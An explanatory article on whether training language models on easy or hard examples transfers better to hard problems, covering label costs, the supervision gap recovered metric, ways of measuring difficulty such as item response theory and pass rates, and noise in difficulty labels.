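# Easy-to-hard generalization in language models: whether training on easy or hard examples transfers better

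## What is being compared when researchers ask whether easy or hard training data is better?

A language model first learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. Developers then usually train it further on problems with known answers to improve its performance on a particular kind of task, such as mathematics or science questions. Easy-to-hard generalization is how well the model does on hard problems when that further training covered only easier ones. Hard-to-easy generalization is how well it does on easy problems after training only on harder ones. Researchers have published conflicting results on how strong each one is, partly because "better" can refer to several comparisons.

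Researchers care about the question mainly because hard examples are expensive. Someone must supply the correct answer, or label, for every training problem, and few people can do that for graduate-level science. Those few also make mistakes. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) cites error rates of up to 40% among PhD holders and PhD students on some specialised physics problems.

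A more recent example is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions for testing the strongest models. It is not training data, but its answers came from the kind of expert who would have to label hard training problems. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked the whole set and passed only 668 questions as written. They repaired another 1,143, in some cases only because the explanation was faulty, and could not settle the remaining 689. After the repairs, the models they tested scored roughly 30 to 40 percentage points higher on the text-only questions whose wording or answer had changed. Some of that rise may come from the method, since the reviewers used leading models' answers as one of their checks, but it suggests that many of the models' apparent failures were due to faults in the questions.

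Other estimates of the exam's error rate vary with the subject and the checker. The research organisation FutureHouse put it at about 29% for chemistry and biology, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Scale AI, one of the exam's makers, found 18% in its own check. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that the exam's answers to 16 of 99 physics questions are incorrect or unphysical.

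Some of the errors are plain mistakes. One computer science question was about speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects it piece by piece. The question asked for the acceptance rate when both are the same model. The official answer was below 1, and Zhai and colleagues corrected it to exactly 1. Other questions have more than one defensible answer. For example, the answer to a question on metal fatigue depends on an assumed maximum number of load cycles. The official answer uses ten million, but one million is equally standard.

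Some problems are so hard that nobody knows the answer, so nobody can label them. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) imitated this situation in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* by giving models full solutions to easier competition problems but only the questions for harder ones. If easy examples were enough, developers could do without most of the costly labels. They might also be able to train models on tasks whose answers people cannot reliably judge. Researchers call the problem of supervising models on such tasks scalable oversight.

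### What "training" means in these experiments

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict ordinary text. That text includes textbooks, research papers and worked solutions of every difficulty, so a model "trained only on easy data" has almost certainly already been trained on hard material. Only the later stage is limited to easy examples. If the model then does well on hard tests, the easy examples may have brought out abilities it already had, which is called elicitation. The model may also have memorized the answers, since researchers usually cannot rule out that the test questions were in the pretraining text.

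The later stage can take several forms. In-context learning puts a few worked examples in the prompt before the question, without changing the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). Hase and colleagues use eight or ten examples. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes the weights to make the model more likely to reproduce given answers or solutions.

A linear probe is a much smaller intervention. The researcher feeds the model a question with one candidate answer and records z, the list of numbers the model computes internally at the last piece of text. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get a score, w·z, and the candidate with the highest score becomes the prediction. Training adjusts only the weights w and leaves the model unchanged, so a probe that does well on hard questions uses information the model had already computed.

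In reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards, the model writes several solutions to each problem, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Labels are cheaper because each problem needs only a correct final answer, not a worked solution. The method still can't train on problems whose answers nobody knows.

### A grid of training and test difficulty

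Nearly every experiment on the subject produces some version of the same table. The rows show the difficulty of the training data, and the columns show the difficulty of the test data. An extra row shows the zero-shot score, which is the model's score without any examples of the task in its prompt or fine-tuning data. In the invented example below, scores are percentages of correct answers, and each trained model had 100 training problems.

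| Training data | Easy tests | Hard tests | All tests (half easy, half hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| Easy | 80 | 38 | 59 |
| Hard | 68 | 40 | 54 |

A developer who cares only about hard problems will choose hard data, which scores 40 on them to easy data's 38. One who wants good results across the board will choose easy data, which averages 59 to hard data's 54. But that average depends on the mix of easy and hard problems in the test set, which implicitly sets how much each difficulty level counts. With these numbers, hard data has the higher average once more than six in seven test problems are hard.

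Accuracy after training also depends on what the model could do beforehand, so subtracting the zero-shot row isolates the effect of training. On hard tests, easy data adds 8 points and hard data adds 10. The 2-point difference looks small when comparing accuracies of 38% and 40%, but it is a fifth of the gain from hard data. Hase and colleagues define the supervision gap recovered (SGR) as the gain from easy data divided by the gain from hard data, both on hard tests. Here it is 8/10, or 80%. If the zero-shot score had been 37%, the same two accuracies would have given an SGR of 1/3. Subtracting the zero-shot row also shows where training lowered accuracy. The model trained on hard data gets 68% of easy problems right, down from 70% before training.

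Accounting for labeling costs can reverse the ranking on hard tests. Suppose an easy label costs one unit and a hard label costs two. The easy data then adds 8 points for 100 units and the hard data adds 10 points for 200, so the easy data gives more per unit. This ratio is only a rough guide because each additional example usually adds less as the training set grows. A fair test spends the same budget on either kind of data, for example on 200 easy problems or 100 hard ones. Hase and colleagues run a comparison of this kind. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (Pikus, Tiwari and Ye, 2025) also discusses annotation budgets but holds the number of problems fixed, which amounts to assuming that easy and hard labels cost the same.

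In chess, whether easy training data helps can depend on which test puzzles are counted. Puzzles on the website Lichess carry an Elo rating, a difficulty score that rises when human players fail to solve them. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models from the GPT-4 family to predict the first move of a puzzle's solution. They trained only on puzzles rated below a cutoff, which they set at various levels between 800 and 1300, and compared the results with the same models zero-shot. The easy training improved performance over all test puzzles. The benefit extended beyond the training range, often up to a rating of 1500 or higher, but on puzzles rated 2000 or more, the fine-tuned models did about as well as zero-shot or slightly worse.

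Burns and colleagues also tested language tasks, rating each example's difficulty by the smallest model that consistently got it right. They kept the training set size and the test set constant while raising the difficulty cutoff for training examples. Accuracy generally rose as the training set included harder examples, although for small models it fell again once the examples were beyond their capacity. Large models often did well when trained only on easy examples. The scores covered the whole test set, so they are weak evidence about accuracy on the hard test examples alone.

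### Two neighbouring research questions

The chess experiment is a side study in that paper, whose main subject is weak-to-strong generalization. There, Burns and colleagues first fine-tune a small model on correct labels and have it label a fresh set of problems, mistakes included. They then fine-tune a much stronger model on those labels. The small model stands in for a human supervisor and the large one for a future system that knows more than its supervisor does. They measure success by the performance gap recovered:

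(strong model with weak labels − weak model) / (strong model with correct labels − weak model)

On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap. Adding a training term that reinforced its own confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. It recovered much less when the task was predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

In weak-to-strong experiments, the strong model gets unreliable labels that cover hard problems too, whereas in easy-to-hard experiments the labels are reliable but only cover problems up to a certain difficulty. Sun and colleagues make the same distinction. The two ratios also use different baselines. Performance gap recovered is measured from the weak supervisor's score, and SGR from the strong model's own zero-shot score. A strong model may beat its weak supervisor without any training, so a high performance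 gap recovered does not imply a high SGR. The two subjects still overlap, because a weak supervisor is likely to be right about easy problems and wrong about hard ones. Burns and colleagues ran the chess experiment because of this overlap.

Curriculum learning concerns the order of the training data. A typical curriculum moves from easy problems to hard ones, so the model trains on both, whereas in an easy-to-hard experiment the model never trains on the hard problems. The two areas of research still share some vocabulary. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026), a study of curricula for deductive reasoning, also tests models on problems harder than any they trained on. It reports a "generalization gap", the accuracy within the training difficulty range minus the accuracy above it. A large gap is weak evidence of poor transfer unless one also knows the zero-shot gap, which is the same difference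 measured before training. In the invented grid, the model trained on easy data scores 42 points lower on hard tests than on easy ones, but the gap was already 40 points before training.

### The earlier case for hard examples

Before 2023, the best-known results favoured hard examples. In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) used RoBERTa-large, a refined version of the language model BERT (later papers often say they used BERT itself). One of their datasets was WinoGrande, in which the model uses some common sense to choose which of two options fills a blank in a sentence. They trained the model on the full dataset and, after each pass, recorded the probability it gave to the correct option. They called an example easy to learn if its average probability was high, hard to learn if the average was low, and ambiguous if the probability varied widely between passes.

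They then trained new models, each on a third of the data. Accuracy was 69.4% with the easiest third, 73.3% with a random third, 77.9% with the hardest third, and 78.7% with the most ambiguous third, which was close to the 79.7% from the full dataset. The test set mixed all difficulties, so these results measure overall accuracy and don't show how training on easy data affects accuracy on hard questions.

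Swayamdipta and colleagues also found limits to the value of difficult examples. When they cut the ambiguous subset to 17% of the data or less, the trained model did no better than guessing. Replacing a tenth of that subset with easy examples made training work again. Many hard-to-learn examples also had wrong labels. The researchers built a detector that flagged examples whose labels the model gave a low average probability, then rechecked a sample by hand. In WinoGrande, 67% of the flagged examples were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the others. Any method that selects problems a model keeps failing will therefore pick up some mislabelled examples along with the difficult ones.

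Fu, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Complexity-Based Prompting for Multi-Step Reasoning*, found a similar advantage for complex examples using in-context learning. They put eight worked examples in the prompt and varied the number of reasoning steps in each. On 200 school-level word problems from the GSM8K dataset, complex examples gave 58.5% accuracy and simple ones 43.0%. Complex examples are longer, so the researchers also compared eight nine-step examples with 24 three-step examples, for a total of 72 steps in each prompt. Accuracy was still higher with the complex examples, at 58.5% compared with 51%. Smaller models showed no meaningful benefit.

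It is less clear whether the complex examples helped on complex problems. In their text, Fu and colleagues report that complex prompts helped mostly on problems with few steps and did about as well as simple prompts on hard ones. That would be hard-to-easy generalization. But in the caption of the accompanying chart, they report the opposite for GSM8K, with simple prompts doing better on simple problems and complex prompts doing better on complex ones.

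Later studies of models with far more pretraining than RoBERTa have produced three findings that are hard to reconcile. Hase and colleagues found that models given only easy examples often do nearly as well on hard tests as models given hard examples. Pikus and colleagues found that in reinforcement learning, training on the hardest tenth of problems gives the largest gains. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found that training at one level of difficulty helps mainly at nearby levels and can reduce accuracy at distant levels to below the zero-shot score.

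## How is difficulty measured, and do the measures agree?

Researchers who compare easy and hard training data must first sort problems by difficulty. Some use how hard people are expected to find each problem, while others use how often language models fail on it. The choice matters because the same problem can be easy by one measure and hard by another.

### Measures based on people and on the text

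Hase and colleagues used seven measures of difficulty on four collections of questions, though no collection had the data for all seven. The simplest measure is grade level. ARC, a set of US school science questions, covers grades 3 to 8, and the researchers called grades 3 to 5 easy and grade 8 hard. From MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, they took science, maths and computing questions and called the high-school ones easy and the college ones hard. Questions often come already labelled with a grade level, but it reflects when schools teach a topic, which is only a rough guide to how many pupils get a question right.

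An expert rating is more direct, and ARC questions have one on a scale of 1 to 3. They also have a level from Bloom's taxonomy, which classifies questions by the thinking they require: remembering, understanding, applying, analysing or evaluating. The Bloom level can understate the difficulty of questions about obscure facts. A question about the date of a minor battle requires only remembering, the lowest level, yet most people would get it wrong.

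Measuring difficulty by length requires no expert. Hase and colleagues counted the words in each question and the characters in each answer, then set the cutoffs for easy and hard at the 30th and 70th percentiles. A longer question may contain more premises to combine, but it may also just be wordy.

For problems that take several steps, difficulty was measured by the number of steps in a human-written solution. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, two or three steps counted as easy and six or more as hard. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no trivia questions, each fact needed to reach the answer counted as a step. "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" requires two facts, when Aristotle lived and when laptops appeared.

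The seventh measure, minimum description length, is based on models' predictions. Its name comes from information theory, where an answer takes fewer bits to encode if a model predicts it confidently. Hase and colleagues trained models on 5, 20, 80, 340 and 900 examples and recorded the probability each gave to the correct answer to a new problem. They averaged these probabilities over the five training sizes and then over four different models. A lower average means a harder problem. For their in-context experiments, they used only the models' confidence before any of this training. They chose models with about 7 billion parameters each, a tenth of the size of the study's main model, to imitate a supervisor who finds some problems too hard to label but wants a stronger model to solve them.

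### Pass rate and item response theory

A model's own pass rate is the most specific measure of difficulty. It is the share of correct solutions when the model attempts a problem several times, and it applies only to that model at that stage of its training. Pikus and colleagues used pass rates to select hard problems for reinforcement learning.

Item response theory (IRT) uses many test-takers instead of one. Its simplest version, the Rasch or one-parameter model, gives each test-taker an ability θ and each problem a difficulty β. The probability of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them:

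P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

If ability equals difficulty, the difference is 0 and the probability is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.50. The probability rises to 1/(1 + 0.135), or about 0.88, when ability is 2 units above difficulty, and falls to 1/(1 + 7.39), or about 0.12, when it is 2 units below. Nobody knows ability (θ) or difficulty (β) in advance, so a program estimates them by finding the values that best explain a table of right and wrong answers.

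Kordi and colleagues treated language models as the test-takers. They used existing results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public website that ran open models on standard tests. For each of six datasets, they had results from between 4,354 and 5,870 models. They then ranked the questions in each dataset by β and divided the ranking into ten equal bins, from 0 (easiest) to 9 (hardest).

If every model answers every question, ranking the questions by their Rasch difficulty β gives the same order as ranking them by the share of models that got them wrong. The Rasch model is more useful when some answers are missing, or when abilities and difficulties need to be on a common scale.

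More elaborate versions add parameters for lucky guesses, for how sharply a question separates strong from weak test-takers, and for a ceiling on even the best test-taker's chances. Kordi and colleagues tried and rejected these versions. In the four-parameter version, questions that no model had answered correctly ended up in the middle difficulty bins, because a low ceiling can explain why every model failed just as well as high difficulty can.

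Refitting the one-parameter ranking with a random quarter of the models hardly changed the order of the questions. Newer models from the Qwen3 family, whose answers were not used in the fitting, also did worse as the bin number rose. A manual check of the hardest GSM8K bin found only five mislabelled questions, under 4% of the bin, whereas mislabelling was common among the hard-to-learn examples of Swayamdipta and colleagues.

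### How far the measures agree

Hase and colleagues compared their measures by rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the problems in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The correlations were fairly low. Even so, their main model, Llama-2-70b, became less accurate as difficulty rose on every measure except answer length on MMLU. These results are compatible because a problem can be hard for several reasons. For example, length and the need for advanced knowledge can each lower accuracy even if they don't occur together.

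Kordi and colleagues found that human-based measures mostly correlated weakly with their IRT scores. The strongest correlations were 0.56 for answer length on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 0.49 for reasoning steps on GSM8K. But neither measure was reliable across datasets. The correlation was −0.08 for reasoning steps on MATH and −0.28 for answer length on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

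Grade level and answer length are only stand-ins for what people find hard, and two other studies used better evidence. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) fitted a Rasch model to the answers of 21 language models to estimate each question's difficulty, then compared the estimates with data from real exam-takers. More than 300 medical students, for example, had tried each of the medical licensing questions. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared the share of eight models that failed each competition maths problem with human-derived difficulty labels.

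| Study | Questions | Human-based measure | Correlation with difficulty for models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kordi and colleagues | MATH | Answer length | 0.56 |
| | GSM8K | Reasoning steps | 0.49 |
| | MATH | Reasoning steps | −0.08 |
| | MMLU-Pro | Answer length | −0.28 |
| Bao and colleagues | AMC and similar contests | Contestants' results | 0.54 |
| | HARP (contest maths) | Human-derived labels | 0.35 |
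| Li and colleagues | SAT maths | Exam-takers' results | 0.39 |
| | Cambridge English reading | Exam-takers' results | 0.31 |
| | SAT reading and writing | Exam-takers' results | 0.30 |
| | US medical licensing | Exam-takers' results | 0.13 |

With real human results, all the correlations are positive but still modest. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of questions. The leaderboard uses only Level 5 problems from MATH, the hardest of that dataset's five levels, and any measure will look weaker when all the problems are similarly difficult for people. The medical questions were too easy for the models. At least 90% of the models solved about three quarters of them, which left little variation in model difficulty to compare with other measures.

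Difficulty measures can also agree because researchers constructed the labels to match. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024) provides six datasets with numerical difficulty scores. The scores for maths contests, programming contests and chess puzzles come from human results, and those for the other three datasets come from the results of models on a leaderboard. According to Kordi and colleagues, Ding and colleagues searched for a subset of models whose rankings best matched human judgements. If so, a good match between the model-based scores and human judgements is weak evidence that language models in general agree with people about difficulty.

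### Problems that are hard for people and easy for models

Kordi and colleagues list questions on which the two kinds of difficulty diverge. One, labeled postgraduate level in a dataset of expert-written science questions, asks for a distinctive feature of High Power Impulse Magnetron Sputtering, a way of depositing thin films. Few people have heard of the technique, but the question is in bin 0, the easiest for models. The technique may have appeared in the models' pretraining data. The question may also be answerable without that knowledge, because the correct option mentions "short, intense plasma pulses", which nearly restates the name.

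A third-grade question shows the reverse. It asks what happens when a force pushes a rolling ball in the direction it is already moving. The answer, that the ball speeds up, is obvious, but the question is in bin 9, and all three of the large models that Kordi and colleagues list got it wrong. Another bin 9 question, from high-school statistics, asks for the minimum sample size for a poll with a 2.5% margin of error. The formula gives 1,536.6, which one must round up to 1,537, and the options include both 1,536 and 1,537. Much of this question's difficulty may come from the rounding and the choice of wrong options.

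In the exams that Li and colleagues studied, questions that people find hard but models find easy are far more common than the reverse. Among the third of questions that exam-takers found hardest, the share that at least 90% of the models solved was 70% for medical licensing, 32% for SAT maths and 22% for Cambridge English reading. Among the third that exam-takers found easiest, the share that most models failed was never above 1.3%. A "hard" training set chosen by human results may therefore contain many problems that the model can already solve.

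Models' difficulty ratings are not a good substitute for test results. The ratings that Li and colleagues collected correlated with human difficulty at only 0.28 on average, and they were little better than chance at predicting which questions the same model would get wrong. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) asked models to sort reading and writing questions into easy, medium and hard. GPT-4.1 did best, scoring 0.578 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The newer GPT-5.4 tended to rate questions as easier than they were.

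Models may nevertheless hold more information about difficulty than their ratings show. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) describes linear probes trained to predict difficulty from a model's activations. The predictions correlated at 0.88 with difficulty for people on contest maths problems, and at 0.58 with difficulty scores based on other models' results on GSM8K. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the contest problems cover a wider range of difficulty than GSM8K's school word problems.

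### Noise in the labels

Even a single model's pass rate is hard to estimate, because whether a sampled solution is correct depends partly on chance. If a model solves certain problems 20% of the time, a researcher who takes five samples per problem will record a pass rate of zero on about a third of them (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

More samples reduce misclassification, but only slowly for problems near the cutoff. If "hard" means a pass rate of at most 10%, a problem with a true pass rate of 15% will be wrongly labeled hard about 27% of the time with 32 samples and about 4% of the time with 128.

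This kind of error has affected a claim about which problems a model can learn. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (Chen, He and Zhao, 2026) examines problems that a model solved less than 10% of the time before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model improved steadily on some of them during training. On others, its pass rate, estimated from 32 samples, was still below 10% at the end, although it had occasionally been rewarded for correct solutions. Chen and colleagues called these problems unlearnable. To reduce noise, they trained each model three times and kept only the problems that met the definition every time. For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, these made up 30% of the initially hard problems.

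To find the cause, they then tried giving every problem the same number of correct solutions in each update, and tried loosening the training method's limits on how far the model can change. Neither change closed the gap. They concluded that the model represents these problems badly and that reinforcement learning can do little to fix this.

Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, repeated the experiment with the same 0.5-billion-parameter model. They trained it five times with GRPO on 1,023 MATH problems, sampling eight solutions per problem at each step. On the supposedly unlearnable problems, the average reward, which is the share of correct solutions, rose by 4.2 percentage points per 100 training steps (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 5.9). It rose by 11.2 points on the learnable hard problems and 38 on the easy ones. Chen and colleagues had chosen the "unlearnable"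 group for its low final pass rate, which guaranteed slow progress in their own runs. Its slow progress in the new runs is better evidence that it really differs from the learnable hard problems.

The group's membership is much less certain. Chakma and colleagues sampled 128 solutions to every problem and found 292 problems with a pass rate of 10% or less. They then applied the rule of Chen and colleagues, which drops a problem if it earned no reward in at least one training run. Across all five runs, this left 74 of the 292. When they dropped only the problems that earned no reward in all five runs, 228 remained. Applying the rule to a single run left between 145 and 150, so the count depended far more on how they combined the runs than on which run they used.

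Adding more runs makes the original rule worse. A problem must look hard in every run to stay in the group, and as the number of runs grows, only problems with a pass rate close to zero will meet that condition. But the rule also removes any problem that goes a whole run without a reward, and those same problems are the most likely to do so. With enough runs, no problems would be left. The rule also removes problems that the model can solve but failed through bad luck. Of the 218 problems removed for lack of reward, the model solved 116 at least once in the later 128-sample test.

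To find out how much of the disagreement came from training, Chakma and colleagues tested one unchanged model twice, with 32 samples per problem each time. They compared the two sets of hard problems by Jaccard similarity, the number of problems in both sets divided by the number in either. The similarity was 0.80, compared with 0.75 between separately trained models. Sampling alone therefore reproduced about 81% of the disagreement, measured as one minus the similarity (0.202 out of 0.249).

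They also worked out how many samples would make the labels repeatable. They estimated how the true pass rates were distributed, then calculated how often two independent tests would put the same problems below the 10% threshold.

| Samples per problem | Predicted overlap between two tests |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 |
| 40 | about 0.80 |
| 128 | 0.88 |
| 242 | 0.90 |
| 2,111 | 0.95 |

They fixed their predictions for 40 and 64 samples before running those tests. The measured overlaps were about 0.03 higher than predicted in both cases, within the stated margins of error. The numbers apply only to this model, dataset and cutoff, since a dataset with few problems near the cutoff would need fewer samples. Pooling the samples also gave a higher overlap. A single estimate from 128 samples gave 0.88, whereas splitting the same samples into four groups of 32 and requiring a problem to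 count as "hard" in every group gave 0.79.

The proposed explanation had a related weakness. Chen and colleagues had compared gradients, the changes to the model's weights that would make the correct solutions to a problem more likely. Easy problems had similar gradients, while unlearnable problems had gradients unlike those of any other problem. But each gradient is an average over correct solutions, and hard problems have few of them. In 200 samples, Chakma and colleagues found a median of 8 correct solutions for the unlearnable group and 65 for the easy one. An average over fewer solutions is noisier, and noise makes gradients look less alike. Before correcting for this, easy problems' gradients were 2.3 times as similar to one another as unlearnable problems' were. With 11 correct solutions for every problem, the ratio fell to 1.5. Only 28 of the 71 unlearnable problems had that many,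 and these were the easier ones, so the corrected ratio may not hold for the whole group.

It is still unclear why these problems are slow to learn. They contributed to fewer training updates, because under GRPO a model learns nothing from a problem when all eight of its solutions are right or all are wrong. But 22% of them contributed at least as often as the average learnable problem, and the model still improved slowly on those. Chakma and colleagues had not saved the text of the solutions, so they couldn't check whether the rewarded ones reached the right answer by bad reasoning, which Chen and colleagues had often observed.

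Their study is also limited because it used one very small model, fewer problems than the original and a much shorter maximum solution length. Allowing longer solutions in the test barely changed which problems counted as hard, but the researchers did not repeat the training with the longer limit. Noisy labels do not necessarily spoil training, either. Two definitions of difficulty that removed 5% and 28% of the usable training signal produced models whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point, though the experiment was too small to rule out a difference of that size.

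### Difficulty of a problem and difficulty for a model

In the Rasch model, a problem's absolute difficulty β is the same for every test-taker, while its relative difficulty depends on θ − β, where θ is the test-taker's ability. A problem with a difficulty of 2 is hard for a model with an ability of 0, which solves it 12% of the time, and easy for one with an ability of 4, which solves it 88% of the time. Grade level and IRT bins are absolute measures, because a problem keeps its label whichever model trains on it. Pass rate is relative and changes as the model learns.

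Absolute difficulty makes sense only if different test-takers find the same problems hard. The Rasch model assumes this, since raising a test-taker's ability θ makes every problem easier but never changes their order. The rolling ball and sputtering examples violate this assumption when the test-takers include both people and models. A difficulty β estimated from thousands of language models therefore depends on that population as well as on the problem. A very stable ranking, like that of Kordi and colleagues, could still be wrong for people or for a new kind of model.

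Among language models, the assumption holds somewhat better. Bao and colleagues found that one model's behaviour helps predict which problems other models fail. They reworded each problem seven ways without changing its meaning and recorded how often the model's answers disagreed. This inconsistency correlated with the other models' failure rate at 0.53 on one maths dataset and 0.56 on the other. The correlation remained positive even among problems the model had answered correctly. Qwen3-8B, for example, solved one problem in its original wording but only two of its seven rewordings. The original answer alone would have made the problem look easy, but three quarters of the other models had failed it.

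The right measure of difficulty depends on the purpose. Someone deciding whether to pay for expert labels needs to know how hard the problems are for people, while someone choosing problems for reinforcement learning needs to know how often the model being trained solves them. These measures can differ greatly for strong models. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 items on which all three human judgements were wrong.

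## Can easy training data nearly match hard data on hard tests?

In Hase and colleagues' main experiments, training on easy data produced 70% to 100% of the improvement on hard questions that training on hard data did. The evidence is strong for school science questions but much weaker for college science, trivia and maths word problems, where the margins of error are wide. Later studies of newer models have found mixed results, perhaps partly because they used different amounts of training data.

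### The experiment

For the main comparison, the researchers left out questions of medium difficulty. They trained one version of a model on easy questions and another on hard ones, then tested both on hard questions outside the training set. Most of their results are for Llama-2-70b, an open model with 70 billion parameters (weights) that Meta released in 2023. They also tested the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2, a chatbot version of Llama-2-70b, Alibaba's Qwen-72b and Mistral's Mixtral-8x7b.

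They used three training methods: in-context learning, linear probes, and fine-tuning with QLoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. For in-context learning, they put ten examples in the prompt for ARC and MMLU, and eight for StrategyQA and GSM8K. The other two methods used 160 examples, which came to about 12 updates in fine-tuning. On StrategyQA and GSM8K, the training examples usually included the reasoning steps as well as the answer, because models do much better on those datasets when they write out their reasoning.

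The training sets were small because hard questions are scarce. The science, maths and computing part of MMLU has only 603 college-level questions, and enough of them had to be kept for the test. A fair comparison also needs equal numbers of easy and hard training examples. To reduce the effect of chance, the researchers ran each experiment five times with different randomly chosen training examples.

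They summarised the results as the supervision gap recovered:

SGR = (easy − zero-shot) / (hard − zero-shot)

All three terms are accuracies on hard test questions. Suppose a model scores 40% zero-shot, 52% after easy training and 55% after hard training. Easy data adds 12 points and hard data adds 15, so the SGR is 12/15, or 80%. A value of 100% means easy data works as well as hard data, and 0% means it works no better than zero-shot. The ratio can fall below 0% if easy data lowers accuracy, or rise above 100% if easy data does better than hard data.

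### Results

The table gives the results for Llama-2-70b with in-context learning. The figures after the ± signs are 95% margins of error, in percentage points.

| Dataset and measure | Easy | Hard | SGR, hard tests | SGR, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, grade level | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 | 96% ± 10 | 100% ± 9 |
| ARC, expert rating | 1 | 3 | 98% ± 36 | 96% ± 8 |
| ARC, Bloom level | 1–2 | 4–5 | 100% ± 20 | 98% ± 8 |
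| MMLU, education level | High school | College | 97% ± 59 | 100% ± 27 |
| StrategyQA, facts needed | 1–2 | 4–5 | 72% ± 93 | 87% ± 32 |
| GSM8K, reasoning steps | 2–3 | 6–11 | 79% ± 60 | 98% ± 39 |

On the science questions, the choice between easy and hard examples made almost no difference. In an example from talk slides by Hase and colleagues, the model scored 83.1% zero-shot, 89.7% after easy examples and 89.9% after hard ones. Easy examples therefore produced 97% of the gain that hard examples did (the SGR).

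Easy data did less well on the two datasets that require several reasoning steps. With QLoRA, the SGR stayed between 70% and 100% on ARC, MMLU and StrategyQA, but transfer was weaker on GSM8K. A developer who wants a model for word problems of every difficulty might still choose easy examples, because in the prompting experiments easy and hard examples gave about the same accuracy on the full range of GSM8K problems. This was because easy examples did better on the easier problems.

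Transfer also weakened as the training questions became easier. On college science questions, training on high-school questions gave an SGR of 97%, eighth-grade questions 74% and third-grade questions 57%. The eighth- and third-grade questions both came from ARC, so the drop from 74% to 57% probably reflects the difference in difficulty. The drop from 97% to 74% is harder to interpret because the high-school questions came from MMLU, the same source as the test.

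A model trained on easy data can have a modest SGR and still be nearly as accurate as one trained on hard data. Hase (2024), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of easy training data*, a summary for the Allen Institute for AI, wrote that a model scored almost as well on college questions after training on third-grade examples as after training on college ones. But the model already had most of that accuracy before training. For Llama-2-70b, training on third-grade examples missed more than two fifths of the improvement available from training on college examples.

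### When the ratio is unreliable

SGR is unstable whenever training on hard data barely improves accuracy. Suppose a model scores 50% zero-shot and 52% after hard training, a gap of two points. If it scores 51.5% after easy training, the SGR is 75%. If it scores 50.5%, the SGR is 25%, and if it scores 52.5%, the SGR is 125%. On a test of 603 questions, one percentage point is about six questions, so six more correct answers after easy training would raise the SGR by about 50 points. With the 15-point gap in the earlier example, they would raise it by only about 7.

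In a first version of the MMLU results, the SGR was 109% for the smallest Llama-2 model, 75% for the middle one and 97% for the largest. But for each model, the accuracies after easy and hard training were within 0.4 points of each other. With a gap that small, an SGR of 75% means the hard (college) examples added at most 1.6 points (0.4/0.25). Easy and hard examples therefore seem to have worked about equally well at every size, and the SGRs should not be used to rank the models.

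Given the margins of error in the table, the MMLU result is compatible with any SGR from 38% to 156%, and the StrategyQA result with anything from below zero to 165%. Hase and colleagues describe their results as statistically significant, but they tested only whether the SGR differs from zero. Even by that standard, the MMLU and StrategyQA results miss the usual 5% threshold, each with a p-value of 0.079. The results would show that easy data is nearly as good as hard data only if the lower ends of their intervals were high. The lower end is above 70% for only two of the six results, both on ARC (86% for grade level and 80% for Bloom level).

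A poor zero-shot prompt can also inflate the ratio. On GSM8K problems of all difficulties, Llama-2-70b scored 4.8% zero-shot and 56.2% with eight randomly chosen examples in the prompt. Eight examples can hardly have taught the model arithmetic, so it could probably already solve many of the problems but didn't with the zero-shot prompt. Easy and hard examples both correct this, which adds the same amount to the SGR's numerator and denominator and pushes the ratio towards 100%. Suppose, for illustration, that accuracy on hard problems is 24% after easy examples and 28% after hard ones. Measured from a zero-shot score of 5%, the SGR is 19/23, or 83%. Measured from a score of 20% with a better zero-shot prompt, it is 4/8, or 50%.

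The models' training data may also have included the test questions. The researchers could not check this for any of the four datasets, and they suspected that Qwen-72b had been trained on StrategyQA questions with written reasoning. If a model has memorized the answers to hard questions, it may need examples only to show it the task, and easy examples would do that as well as hard ones. The researchers recommend repeating the work on private test sets or on questions written after the models' pretraining data was collected.

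### When hard labels cost more or contain more errors

The researchers trained linear probes on 10 to 320 examples and compared easy and hard data at equal labeling budgets, assuming that a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one. Easy data gave higher accuracy on hard tests more often than not. The exceptions were StrategyQA and the ARC questions sorted by Bloom level, where hard data matched or outperformed easy data at larger budgets.

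The result depends on the assumed cost ratio. To support their ratio, the researchers note that their part of MMLU has 1,143 high-school questions and 603 college ones, or about two to one. But question counts are weak evidence of what a label costs. The case for easy data is much stronger than in this experiment if a specialist charges ten times as much as a teacher. Hard problems from a textbook with an answer key may cost the same to label as easy ones, which would remove the cost argument for easy data.

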